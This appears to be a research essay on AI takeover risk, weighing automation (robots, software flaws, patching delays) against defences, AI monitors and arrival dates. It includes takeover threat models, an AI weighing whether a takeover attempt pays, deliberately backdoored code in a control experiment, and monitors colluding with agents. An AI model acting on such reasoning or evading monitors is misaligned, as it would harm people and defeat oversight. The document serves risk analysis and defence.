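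If Forethought is right, existing machines will become more useful to an AI as their number grows. An AI that arrived in 2027 and became superintelligent within months would have few robots and little need of them. One that arrived in 2045 might spend years at roughly human level, in a world with many robots that it would need years to build itself. People would also have those years to notice what it was doing, and could use AI they still trusted to help them respond. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI that arrived late would still have the robots, but people would not have those years to notice and respond.

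Automation could also speed up takeoff. If advanced AI arrives late and takeoff then depends on making more chips, highly automated chip plants and power stations would remove some of the delay. Automated factories would help a hostile AI act without people, and could also help it become more capable before people had worked out what to do.

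## Defences that would also have improved

People usually take longer to install a defence than to invent it. In 1995 Netscape released a way to encrypt traffic between browsers and websites, but browsers didn't load most pages that way until about 2017. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, helped speed this up by giving website owners free certificates and software to set them up automatically.

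If advanced AI arrived later, people would have more years for both steps. Whether those years would make up for the extra levers depends mainly on how many defences people had installed by then. The table matches each kind of lever with its main defence.

| Lever | Defence | What exists now | What slows installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that someone could hijack | Secure software and hardware | Ways to prove that code lacks certain flaws; physical limits on what a machine can do | Old equipment stays in service for a decade or more |
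| Automated weapons | Rules on who can give orders | Coded locks and split command, which armies use for nuclear weapons | Commanders fear delay in a war |
| Delegated decisions | Audits and human sign-off | Ordinary accounting practice | Checking costs money, and fewer people can do it well |
| All of these | AI monitors that owners have good reason to trust | Research versions | Monitors need access to records, and may share the weaknesses of the AI they watch |

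### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Attackers can use extra years too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that in simple models of land invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Suppose two countries share a 100 km border and a battalion can guard 10 km of it. If neither side has an army, nobody invades. If each side has one battalion, the invader can cross almost anywhere, because the defender can guard only a tenth of the border. If each side has ten, the invader has to fight its way through wherever it crosses. Growing both armies equally therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

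Software works in a similar way, because an attacker needs a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side has the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender doesn't is p × (1 − p), so the chance that the attacker has at least one way in is

1 − (1 − p × (1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
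|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The attacker rarely finds any flaws when neither side looks hard for them, and when both look very hard, the defender has already fixed nearly all the flaws the attacker finds.

This simplified version assumes that every flaw the defender finds is fixed on every machine. If owners install each fix on only 90% of their machines, the last row rises from 9% to 68% for a typical machine. Even if the defender found every flaw, it would still be 65%. Beyond a certain point, then, getting fixes installed helps a defender much more than searching harder, which gains almost nothing.

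Later in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe took up the same question for AI, including drone swarms and tools that find software flaws. Such tools make searching easier for everyone, which moves both sides down the table. Researchers including Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley argued in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) that attackers would probably gain first. Defenders need time to install fixes, and they need more reliable tools, because nobody would run a repair program that broke one computer in ten, while an attack program that fails nine times out of ten is still useful.

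### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI found software flaws in 2026 much faster than people could fix them. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count gave 97,664 a day later. Both counts are more than twice the 48,150 recorded in all of 2025. VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching is the main reason for the increase.

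Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, and VulnCheck says this share has stayed steady. But the number of flaws has doubled, so defenders face about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with about 670 in 2025 if the same share held then. Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026).

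Flaws found with AI seem to be about as dangerous as others. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck (2026) confirmed that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. Tsarfaty and Begam found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (2026) that exploitation is concentrated in a small group of serious flaws, so defenders can prioritise those.

The best public record of how quickly people fix AI-found flaws comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to the company's strongest models. By 2 November, its public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The same website also gives a higher figure of 629 patched out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic, 2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026)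 explains that this figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Even on that count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight.

The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is widening. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws to its total and marked 15 more as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone. Its comparison is also a little unfair, because nobody had yet checked most of the new findings. Anthropic's ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

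Still, Anthropic agrees that the bottleneck is people's capacity to check reports, write fixes and get them installed. Many maintainers are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who runs curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 weren't security flaws and six were real but minor. Each false report takes up time he could have spent on a real one.

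After a maintainer releases a fix, the owners of the affected machines still have to install it. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that owners took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to patch other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Attackers were much faster, exploiting high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).

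Publishing a flaw warns owners, but it also shows attackers where to look. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on OpenEMR, free medical-records software that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. VulnCheck catalogued a batch of the software's flaws on 8 November 2026 and set up decoy copies of it. Attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours.

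Old flaws also remain useful to attackers, who have little reason to invent new methods while the old ones still work. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) examined 1,656 flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as exploited. For 47% of them, exploitation was confirmed more than a year after the flaw was published. CISA started the list only in 2021 and then added many older flaws, so some attacks probably happened earlier than this figure suggests.

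AI companies can give defenders an advantage by letting them use the best models first. According to the Moody's report, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that the hacking abilities of models anyone can download are four to seven months behind those of the best models. If defenders used that lead to find a flaw, an owner who took the median 87 days to fix it would finish in time. The slower half of owners might not, and the lead has shrunk from an earlier estimate of six to ten months.

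From January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days rather than 90 before publishing serious software flaws that it has reported, because another AI is increasingly likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

### Equipment that outlasts its security

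Most offices replace their computers every three to five years. Industrial control equipment typically lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A pump controller that a water company bought in 2025 could still be running in 2040.

Old equipment remains vulnerable even after someone has invented a better design. The manufacturer may have stopped writing updates or gone out of business. The processor may be too weak to check digital signatures. Installing an update may mean stopping a chemical plant, so managers wait for the next planned shutdown, which might come once a year at a plant that runs around the clock. One old controller can also expose newer machines that accept its commands.

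Suppose every controller sold from the start of 2028 were secure, and owners replaced their controllers at a steady rate.

| Arrival of advanced AI | Secure share if controllers last 15 years | Secure share if they last 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | None | None |
| End of 2035 | 53% | 32% |
| End of 2045 | 100% | 72% |

Delay helps a great deal here. But the table overstates the benefit, because researchers will find flaws in some of the "secure" models after owners have installed them, and those models will also stay in service for 15 years.

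After a scare, owners can quickly protect old machines without replacing them, for example by taking them off the public internet. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the number of internet-exposed controllers in France made by Danfoss, which supplies refrigeration equipment, had fallen 71% by 15 October 2026, days after the attack on supermarket fridges. The experts who defend industrial equipment are also getting better tools. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic began working with 11 firms in October to give them access to its AI.

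### Software with machine-checked proofs

Programmers can rule out some flaws before anyone uses the software. They write an exact statement of what the program must never do, such as read outside its own part of memory, and a mathematical proof that it never does. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the proof. The proof covers every input the statement describes, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried.

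Proving that software is correct used to take far too much work for ordinary programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work of verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, at about 20 person-years. Verifying CompCert, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, took about three.

AI has greatly reduced the work this takes. In February 2026, Theorem, a company that builds AI for this purpose, reported that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another with about two days of human effort. It estimated that people would have needed 2.75 years. In October, Anthropic and Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that many programs share). In some cases Claude first had to fix flaws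 it found.

Libraries are a good place to start, because one proof can protect every product that uses the code. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since the checker rejects proofs with mistakes, but they still have to make sure that the statement being proved is the right one. Some of the October proofs cover only small test programs and inputs up to a set size, so they rule out certain crashes but don't cover other ways to break in. No proof would have stopped the hackers who got into a Polish heating plant partly through a badly configured mobile network. A proven library also doesn't help a 2015 controller if its owner never installs it.

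### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that people should deliberately speed up technologies that make defence easier. He calls this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. His examples in *My techno-optimism* (2023) include infrastructure that keeps working when its supplies fail, cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, secure computers, and better ways for people to spot false information.

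Buterin's reasons are partly political. Small communities can stay free without a powerful protector where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but where attack is easy people need such a protector, who may turn on them. He therefore distrusts plans in which one trusted group builds the most powerful AI and keeps everyone else from doing the same.

In July 2025 he applied this to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He objected that the AI in the scenario becomes extremely capable while everyone else's defences hardly change. He argued that if AI could cure most diseases by then, people could also use it to detect and block new ones.

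Nick Bostrom suggested favouring protective technologies in 2002, but his *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that they will always be enough. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, and argues that we were partly lucky that physics didn't allow it. Some future invention might be easy to attack with and nearly impossible to defend against. Yudkowsky instead compares facing a superintelligence to playing a much stronger chess player, where you can predict that you will lose without knowing how. On that view, people would defend against the attacks they had thought of, and the AI would use one they hadn't.

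Software flaws only partly support Buterin's case for accelerating defence. The same AI tools help both attackers and defenders find flaws, so accelerating defence has to include installing the fixes. Companies make little profit from doing that for other people's old equipment.

Buterin, the best-known advocate of building defences first, doesn't think defence is enough if AI advances quickly. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he saw a good chance that AGI would arrive within three years and superintelligence three years after that. He proposed making the people who build and use AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to delay advanced AI and give people time to prepare.

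### Robots that are harder to misuse

Unlike pump controllers, most of the robots that matter don't exist yet. Vermeer and colleagues, whose RAND paper described a hijacked fleet attacking a port, suggest several ways to design them.

Under the rule that a robot should have only the abilities its job requires, a robot that doesn't handle objects wouldn't have hands, one that works near old people would have a limited grip, and few would carry enough computing power to run AGI. Regulators would ask makers to justify each extra ability.

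Robots would accept software updates only while standing still and plugged into an authorised station. An attacker who took over a maker's wireless network then couldn't change a million robots mid-task. Robots would also get security fixes regularly, because they have to charge anyway.

A robot that malfunctioned would shut down safely, which is harder for a drone than for a floor cleaner. RAND's priorities for the machine are, in order, to avoid people, to avoid important infrastructure, and to reach a place where it can wait for repair. Sites such as oil refineries could also broadcast keep-out signals that every mobile robot had to obey.

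Some of these measures would withstand a hijacking better than others. An attacker who controlled a robot's software could make it ignore the keep-out signal, unless the receiver were a separate device wired to cut the motors. A weak motor would still limit what the robot could do. But buyers most want to avoid physical limits, because they pay for a humanoid that can do many jobs. RAND's researchers admit that few restrictions, if any, would cost the economy nothing, and that inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines.

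They warn that such measures are easiest to introduce before robots spread, while designs, standards and users' habits can still change. On the fast path in the earlier humanoid forecasts, about a million humanoids would have shipped by the end of 2030 and about 45 million by the end of 2045. A rule that took effect in 2031 would miss only about 2% of those 45 million. If it took effect in 2040, tens of millions of people might already own robots without the safeguards.

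### Rules that people follow under pressure

Governments have known for decades how to stop a person from using a weapon alone. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe that would open only with a code from higher up. The navy didn't fit similar controls to its submarine missiles until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the air force set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 because it worried that locks might delay a launch. The air force has denied this.

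Armed robots would create the same conflict between control and speed. Extra years would help most if governments used the time to agree on such rules, at home or in the Geneva talks, and to practise using them.

Companies find it hard to keep people alert when the software they check is nearly always right. Airports have had the same problem, because a baggage screener might go years without seeing a real gun. They use software that occasionally adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image and records whether the screener spots it. A hospital or city could likewise slip false invoices among the real ones to test its checkers. The method is cheap and decades old, but a company has to be willing to find out how badly its checkers are doing.

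### AI that watches other AI

No office could afford to have people check everything that AI agents do. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested an alternative in *AI Control* (2023). GPT-4, the stronger model, wrote short programs and sometimes tried to hide a deliberate flaw in them. GPT-3.5, which the researchers trusted because it was too weak to plot against them, rated how suspicious each program looked. The most suspicious programs were then checked carefully, up to a set limit, and the experiment assumed that people could do these checks correctly. This worked much better than simpler precautions.

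The example of the city purchasing agent that pays itself twenty times a year shows why. Staff who checked one invoice in a hundred at random had an 18% chance of looking at at least one of the twenty. If an AI monitor chose the invoices for them instead, and had only a one in five chance of picking out each false one, staff would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

That figure assumes that the misses are independent. If the monitor had a blind spot, such as trusting any supplier with a tidy website, all twenty invoices could pass. A monitor built from the same model as the agent would be especially likely to share its blind spots, and might cooperate with it. A company could reduce this risk by buying the monitor and the agent from different suppliers.

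Monitors of this kind could also check the orders going to a robot fleet or a drone unit. Whether extra years would improve them depends on takeoff speed. If the newest AI is only slightly ahead of the last one that people have good reason to trust, the older AI can probably follow what the newer one does. If AI went far beyond human ability within months, people might have to watch a superintelligence with a much less capable monitor, even after many years of preparation.

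### Defences that are also levers

Many of these defences work by giving software more power. In 2024, CrowdStrike's security program crashed 8.5 million computers. It was able to do this because customers had let it run in the most sensitive part of Windows, where it needed to be to catch attackers. A misaligned AI system or hostile government that controlled such a program could do much more damage.

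Better defences would often make this worse. Maintainers are overwhelmed, so the obvious remedy is to let AI write and install fixes without waiting for people. That would shorten the 87 days considerably, but it would also give an AI permission to change the software on millions of machines, which is one of the most useful powers a hostile system could have.

Attackers could also misuse RAND's designs. Its researchers want people to be able to take control of a malfunctioning robot through an encrypted link and send it away from danger. Anyone who stole the keys to that link could command every robot that used it. False keep-out signals could hold fire-fighting drones away from a burning refinery, and a false shutdown order could stop a city's driverless ambulances. If an attacker got into the system that supplies the update stations, the stations would spread a malicious update to most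 of a fleet within a day or so.

A defence is less dangerous if it can only warn or only refuse. For example, a monitor that can only hold payments for a person to review might delay a payment, but it can't steal the money. However, a system that can refuse to let a power station start could cause a blackout, and a monitor that can only warn is too slow against an attack that takes seconds.

Owners could also install an automatic fix on 1% of machines first, wait a day, and keep the old version ready, though attackers would get the extra day as well. Splitting authority between suppliers would stop one compromised company from reaching everything. Machine-checked proofs and weak motors are the safest defences in this respect because they give nobody new authority. Later arrival of advanced AI would look better if people spent the extra years mainly on these than if they spent them on automated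 defenders with access to everything.

### Practice with weaker AI

Some people think the greatest benefit of advanced AI arriving later would be practice. Altman argues similarly in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that releasing gradually more powerful systems gives people, governments and institutions time to adapt. By 2045, judges would have decided thousands of cases about AI agents, and insurers would know which safeguards prevent losses. Engineers with fifteen years' experience of AI tools would be better at noticing when one was behaving oddly.

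The events of 2026 partly support this. Within eight months of Project Glasswing's launch, Anthropic had announced its shorter deadlines, and curl had started handling reports of minor flaws in public because it was receiving so many. Neither change would have been easy to plan in advance.

But attackers get the same practice. Rapid7, a security company, found AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, so most attackers are still learning to use it. Google's researchers think hackers are already getting better at using AI to work out which flaw a new fix repairs and attack machines that don't have it yet.

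Everyday use also teaches people little about a misaligned system that hides its goals. Exercises like Greenblatt and Shlegeris's are closer to the real problem because the researchers told the stronger model to deceive them and then checked whether they could catch it. Companies could run such exercises on their own payment systems and robot fleets with today's models. Companies that started in 2027 would have run them with many generations of AI by 2045, if they kept enough skilled people to play the defenders.

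## Weighing the added levers against the added defences

If advanced AI arrives later, a harmful system will have more machines to act through, and people will have better ways to stop it. Nobody has measured either change, but a simple formula can show how the two combine and which unknown numbers matter most. The formula is not a forecast, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented.

### A formula for the risk

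Let q be the chance that a powerful AI system is misaligned or that someone turns it to catastrophic use, and let s be the chance that the resulting attempt succeeds. The risk is then

q × s

Automation mainly changes s. Its effect is easiest to calculate with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% chance of success means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose the odds rise in proportion to levers and fall in proportion to defences:

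new odds = old odds × (growth in levers ÷ growth in defences)

Economists use rules like this for many kinds of contest, including sport and war. In one version, the ratio form, a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so its odds are its own effort divided by its opponent's. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya surveyed the theory behind such rules and found that four kinds of argument lead to the ratio form. That makes it a sensible default, but it doesn't show that a takeover would work the same way.

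Suppose that with early arrival q is 30% and s is 20%, so the risk, q times s, is 6%. With late arrival, levers triple and defences double, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375 and s becomes about 27%. If q is still 30%, the risk rises to about 8%. If the extra years of safety work cut q to 20%, the risk falls to about 5.5%, and late arrival is slightly safer. The risk is the same for both dates if q falls to 22%.

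The table keeps the same starting point and changes how fast levers and defences grow.

| Growth in levers | Growth in defences | Chance of success (s) | Risk if q stays at 30% | q at which the risk is 6% again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times | 16% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 3 times | 2 times | 27% | 8.2% | 22% |
| 3 times | None | 43% | 12.9% | 14% |
| 10 times | 2 times | 56% | 16.7% | 11% |

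This formula measures levers and defences by their effect, not by the number of machines. Eight times as many welding arms might barely help an AI, while a few thousand robots that can run power stations might help it enormously. Defences double when people do something that halves the AI's odds, such as recovering hijacked machines much faster.

The formula also assumes that doubling a side's strength doubles its odds, but in some contests a small advantage is decisive. If the odds rose with the square of the ratio of strengths, tripled levers and doubled defences would make s 36%, and q would have to fall to 17% to cancel the change. If they rose with its square root, s would be 23% and q would have to fall to 26%.

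### Why a stronger AI gains less from extra machines

The starting value of s matters as much as the number of robots. If an AI would succeed 95% of the time even in a world with few machines, its odds of success are 19 to 1. Tripling the levers and doubling the defences raises the odds to 28.5 to 1, which makes s about 97%. With q at 30%, the risk rises from 28.5% to 29%.

| Chance of success with early arrival | With late arrival | Risk if q stays at 30% | q at which the two dates are equally dangerous |
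|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.3% → 0.4% | 20% |
| 20% | 27% | 6% → 8.2% | 22% |
| 50% | 60% | 15% → 18% | 25% |
| 80% | 86% | 24% → 25.7% | 28% |
| 95% | 97% | 28.5% → 29% | 29.5% |

The last column comes from a short rule. If levers grow k times as much as defences, q has to fall to this fraction of its old value:

s + (1 − s) ÷ k

With s at 20% and k at 1.5, the fraction is 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or 73%, and 73% of 30% is 22%. In the worst case, however large k becomes, the fraction can't drop below s. A 5% cut in q would therefore always be enough to offset what robots add for an AI that started with a 95% chance, while for an AI that started at 20%, q might have to fall by as much as 80%.

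Defences matter little against the AI with a 95% chance, for the same reason that levers matter little to it. Doubling them while levers stayed the same would only lower its chance to 90%. Nearly all the benefit of waiting would therefore have to come from a lower q. If safety work cut q from 30% to 20%, the risk would fall from 28.5% to about 19%, regardless of how automated the world became.

The table implies that automation should worry people most if they think an AI takeover would be difficult. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic case for worrying about AI, which he finds in the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, relies heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. People who accept that assumption have little reason to care how many robots exist when advanced AI arrives.

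### Whether better odds would make an AI likelier to try

The formula treats q and s as separate, but an AI that weighs its prospects would consider s before deciding whether to act. Carlsmith argues that when success is far from certain, the decision also depends on how bad failure would be for the AI and how much better success would be than its best peaceful alternative.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at zero, and carrying on peacefully at 25. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success, s, is above 25%. A small increase in levers that raises s from 20% to 27% would therefore turn an AI that was no immediate danger into one that attempts a takeover.

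Real systems would differ in how much they disliked failure, so the overall change would be more gradual. If the share willing to try rose in proportion to s, q would rise from 30% to 41% in the first example, and the risk would rise from 6% to 11% rather than 8%. Safety work alone would then have to cut q to about 16%, rather than 22%, to cancel the effect of the machines.

Carlsmith describes another way extra routes to power could matter. Developers might train an AI to be strongly averse to certain acts, such as deceiving people. If it could take over only by deceiving people, even fairly crude training might be enough to stop it. An AI that arrived in 2027 might have to lie to thousands of workers to get its physical work done. One that arrived in 2045 might be able to use robots instead and never need to do anything it was trained to avoid.

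These effects would be weaker for an AI that didn't compare options in this way, and would disappear for one whose peaceful prospects were good enough. An AI that valued carrying on peacefully at 60 would still refuse to gamble at 27%.

### Published estimates of risk by arrival date

Several people have estimated how the danger from AI depends on when it arrives. None of those who explained their estimates counted robots or automated factories as something the AI could use.

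McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. He assumed that each further year of alignment research would reduce this risk by about one percentage point, which would make it 45% if superintelligence arrived in 2027, 37% in 2035 and 27% in 2045.

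McAleese then considered the risks of waiting, using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up while the world remains in a dangerous condition. A step risk comes with one event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese estimated that all state risks together add about 0.003 percentage points a year, some 300 times less than the yearly gain from alignment research. He put step risks from other inventions, including engineered diseases, much higher, at about 8% over the century. A well-aligned superintelligence could help people get through those, so he did not think a delay of centuries would be wise.

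Automation fits neither category, because it would make the step to superintelligence more dangerous the longer people waited to take it. McAleese's closest equivalent is an overhang of spare computing power, which he thought would probably increase the danger. His other factors are war and possible genetic enhancement of human intelligence. He does not include the machines already in place as a factor. He mentions autonomous weapons, but as a separate dangerous technology and not as something a misaligned superintelligence might take over.

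Lifland, who later became one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, expected less benefit from waiting. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 60% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 55% for the 2030s and 50% for 2040 to 2060. He thought longer timelines would help most if alignment needed a lot of hard technical work, because they would leave more time to train researchers. He was less sure that the extra time would make governments and companies cooperate better, since whoever was leading by then might not care about alignment at all.

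Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus fall much faster. On its 2022 question about AGI's arrival date and existential risk, the forecast risk is 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% after that. The page gives no reasons for these forecasts, so it's unclear whether the forecasters considered robots.

The formula can show how much these estimates would change if they had left automation out. The last column of the table gives the smallest factor by which extra levers, net of any defences not already counted, would have to multiply an AI's odds of success to cancel the whole benefit of waiting.

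| Forecast | Early arrival | Late arrival | Smallest factor that would cancel the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 60% (2025 to 2030) | 50% (2040 to 2060) | 1.5 |
| McAleese | 45% (2027) | 27% (2045) | 2.2 |
| Metaculus | 50% (2025 to 2029) | 16% (2040 to 2059) | 5.3 |

These are minimums because they assume that every attempt the forecaster feared is certain to happen. If only some systems would be hostile, those systems must already have a higher chance of success than the overall risk, and a higher chance is harder to raise. If Lifland's 50% combined a 70% chance of a hostile AI with a 71% chance that it would succeed, the factor would have to be 2.4.

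Tripling the levers and doubling the defences gives a factor of 1.5, which could at most cancel Lifland's fall and would leave most of Metaculus's in place. The tenfold growth in the earlier table gives a factor of 5, enough to cancel McAleese's fall if his figures implied a high q, but not quite enough to cancel Metaculus's. So most of these numbers still support the case that later is safer if automation is moderate, but that case might fail under the fastest growth in robots that seems plausible by 2045.

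Growiec and Prettner's more detailed formula also leaves out automation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) multiplies the chance that "transformative AI" arrives by the chance that it takes over and the chance that its goals are bad. The goals may be bad from the start, or they may become harmful later with nobody able to correct them. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, better than people. If every chance in the formula is 50%, the total is about 19%. If added levers raised the odds of a takeover by half, from 1:1 to 3:2, the chance of a takeover would be 60% and the total would be 22.5%.

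An AI might be given control of factories and power grids because it behaved well, and it would still have that control if its goals later changed. Safety work would have to reduce the risk of such a change as well as the risk of bad goals at the start.

### Why Forethought expects later to be safer

Forethought's Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill give three reasons to expect less takeover risk if advanced AI arrives later. More people and money will have gone into preventing a takeover. Researchers will know more about alignment, security and related subjects. And AI will probably improve more slowly once it arrives.

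They put weight on the last of these because a sudden jump in ability would leave people less time to react and undermine the most promising precautions, which use weaker AI to restrain stronger AI.

Taylor and MacAskill also give a reason why early arrival might be safer. Today's AI first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives it a good understanding of what people value and makes it easier to train to act on those values. An AI that had learned from scratch by playing strategy games such as StarCraft would be harder to teach those values. If advanced AI arrives late, companies may have replaced today's methods with less safe ones. They still think it "quite likely" that the risk is lower if advanced AI arrives later.

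Automation isn't among their reasons for doubt. The other drawbacks of waiting they name, such as a stronger position for China, mostly make the future worse if people avoid a takeover, rather than making a takeover more likely.

A slower takeoff also lengthens the period in which ready-made machines help an AI most, an effect they don't discuss. Whether a slower takeoff is still good overall depends on how well people use the time, and Taylor and MacAskill's case is stronger if weaker AI monitors robot fleets and power stations as well as chatbots.

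Estimates like these also describe worlds in which AI happens to arrive late, not the effect of delaying it. If AI arrives in 2045 because the research was hard, takeoff will probably be slow, which is part of why Taylor and MacAskill think the risk is lower. If it arrives in 2045 because governments banned large training runs for 18 years, robots and chips may have kept improving, and takeoff could be fast once the ban ended. That world would have the extra levers without a slow takeoff, one of the main benefits of late arrival.

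### When the delay happens

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studied when to launch a superintelligence from the point of view of people alive now. In his models, waiting makes a launch safer because safety work progresses, but about 170,000 people a day die of disease, old age and other causes that a superintelligence might prevent. The models don't include any increase in danger as the world becomes more automated. Bostrom mentions "vast swarms of autonomous drones" as something that might kill people before the launch, which in his models is a reason to launch sooner. He doesn't treat the drones as something the launched AI could use.

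His models distinguish waiting before AGI exists from waiting after it exists but before anyone fully deploys it. Until AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study the real system and use it to help them, so he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then a long slowdown. For many of the settings he tried, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

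In the formula, a short pause adds few levers. If levers grew by 10% during a one-year pause and defences didn't improve, s would rise from 20% to about 22%, and q would only have to fall from 30% to 28% to make up for it. Researchers who can study the actual system could well manage that. By contrast, in an 18-year delay before AGI, levers triple and q has to fall to 22% through research on weaker systems.

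The comparison weakens if the number of robots grows during the pause. Companies with AGI, even under restrictions, would want to use it to design robots and run factories, and rival armies would want it for weapons. So a short pause would need limits on those uses as well as on the AI's freedom.

### Four assumptions that decide the result

People may disagree about whether later arrival is safer because they assume different values in the formula. The table starts from the first example, where levers triple, defences double, q falls from 30% to 22%, and early and late arrival both carry a 6% risk. Each row changes one assumption and gives the new risk for late arrival.

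| Assumption | Makes late arrival safer | Makes late arrival more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Whether robots depend on progress in frontier AI | They do, so levers grow only 1.5 times: 3.5% | They don't, and levers grow 6 times: 9.4% |
| How fast owners install defences | Quickly, so defences grow 4 times: 3.5% | Slowly, so defences grow 1.2 times: 8.5% |
| How q changes with time | It falls to 10%: 2.7% | It stays at 30%: 8.2% |
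| How far AI exceeds people when it acts | Early AI is far ahead, with a 95% chance of success: 6%, against 28.5% for early arrival | Late AI is far ahead, with a 95% chance of success: 21%, against 6% for early arrival |

The last row affects the result most, and a late arrival could put the world in either column. The slower takeoff that Forethought expects would put it in the left-hand column, while the compute overhang that worries Kokotajlo would put it in the right-hand one. With an overhang, the danger comes mostly from the spare chips, so having fewer robots would do little to reduce it.

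Scott Alexander's estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* bear on the same row. He estimates the length of the gap between two milestones, the first being AI able to do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and the second AI that clearly outthinks the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. He gives an even chance that this gap will last less than four years, and a one in four chance that it will last less than one. He expects companies to take longer than that to put the first kind of AI to work throughout the economy. If he is right, the extra automation that human-level AI brings will often be unfinished when AI becomes far more capable, and the machines that matter most will be those that companies built before human-level AI existed. The number of those machines depends on when human-level AI arrives.

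People can do more about q than about any other row. Under McAleese's assumption of steady progress, a 30% chance would fall to 12% over 18 years if all of the improvement came from q. But q could fall much less if Bostrom is right that research progresses only moderately before AGI exists, and if companies move to new methods that older research doesn't fit. McAleese himself allowed for diminishing returns and for research that turns out to apply to the wrong kind of AI.

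### Misuse by a small group

More years of safety work might reduce q much less for misused systems than for misaligned ones. Alignment research helps an AI do what its developers and users intend, which doesn't stop a user who intends harm. Developers can train an AI to refuse harmful requests, but a president or company head who controls the training can remove the refusals.

Delay could even raise the risk. McAleese points out that cheaper computing would let more organisations build a superintelligence, and in the worst case anyone with a personal computer could. If each group with such a system had a 1% chance of using it to try to seize power, the chance that at least one tried would be about 5% with five groups and about 40% with fifty.

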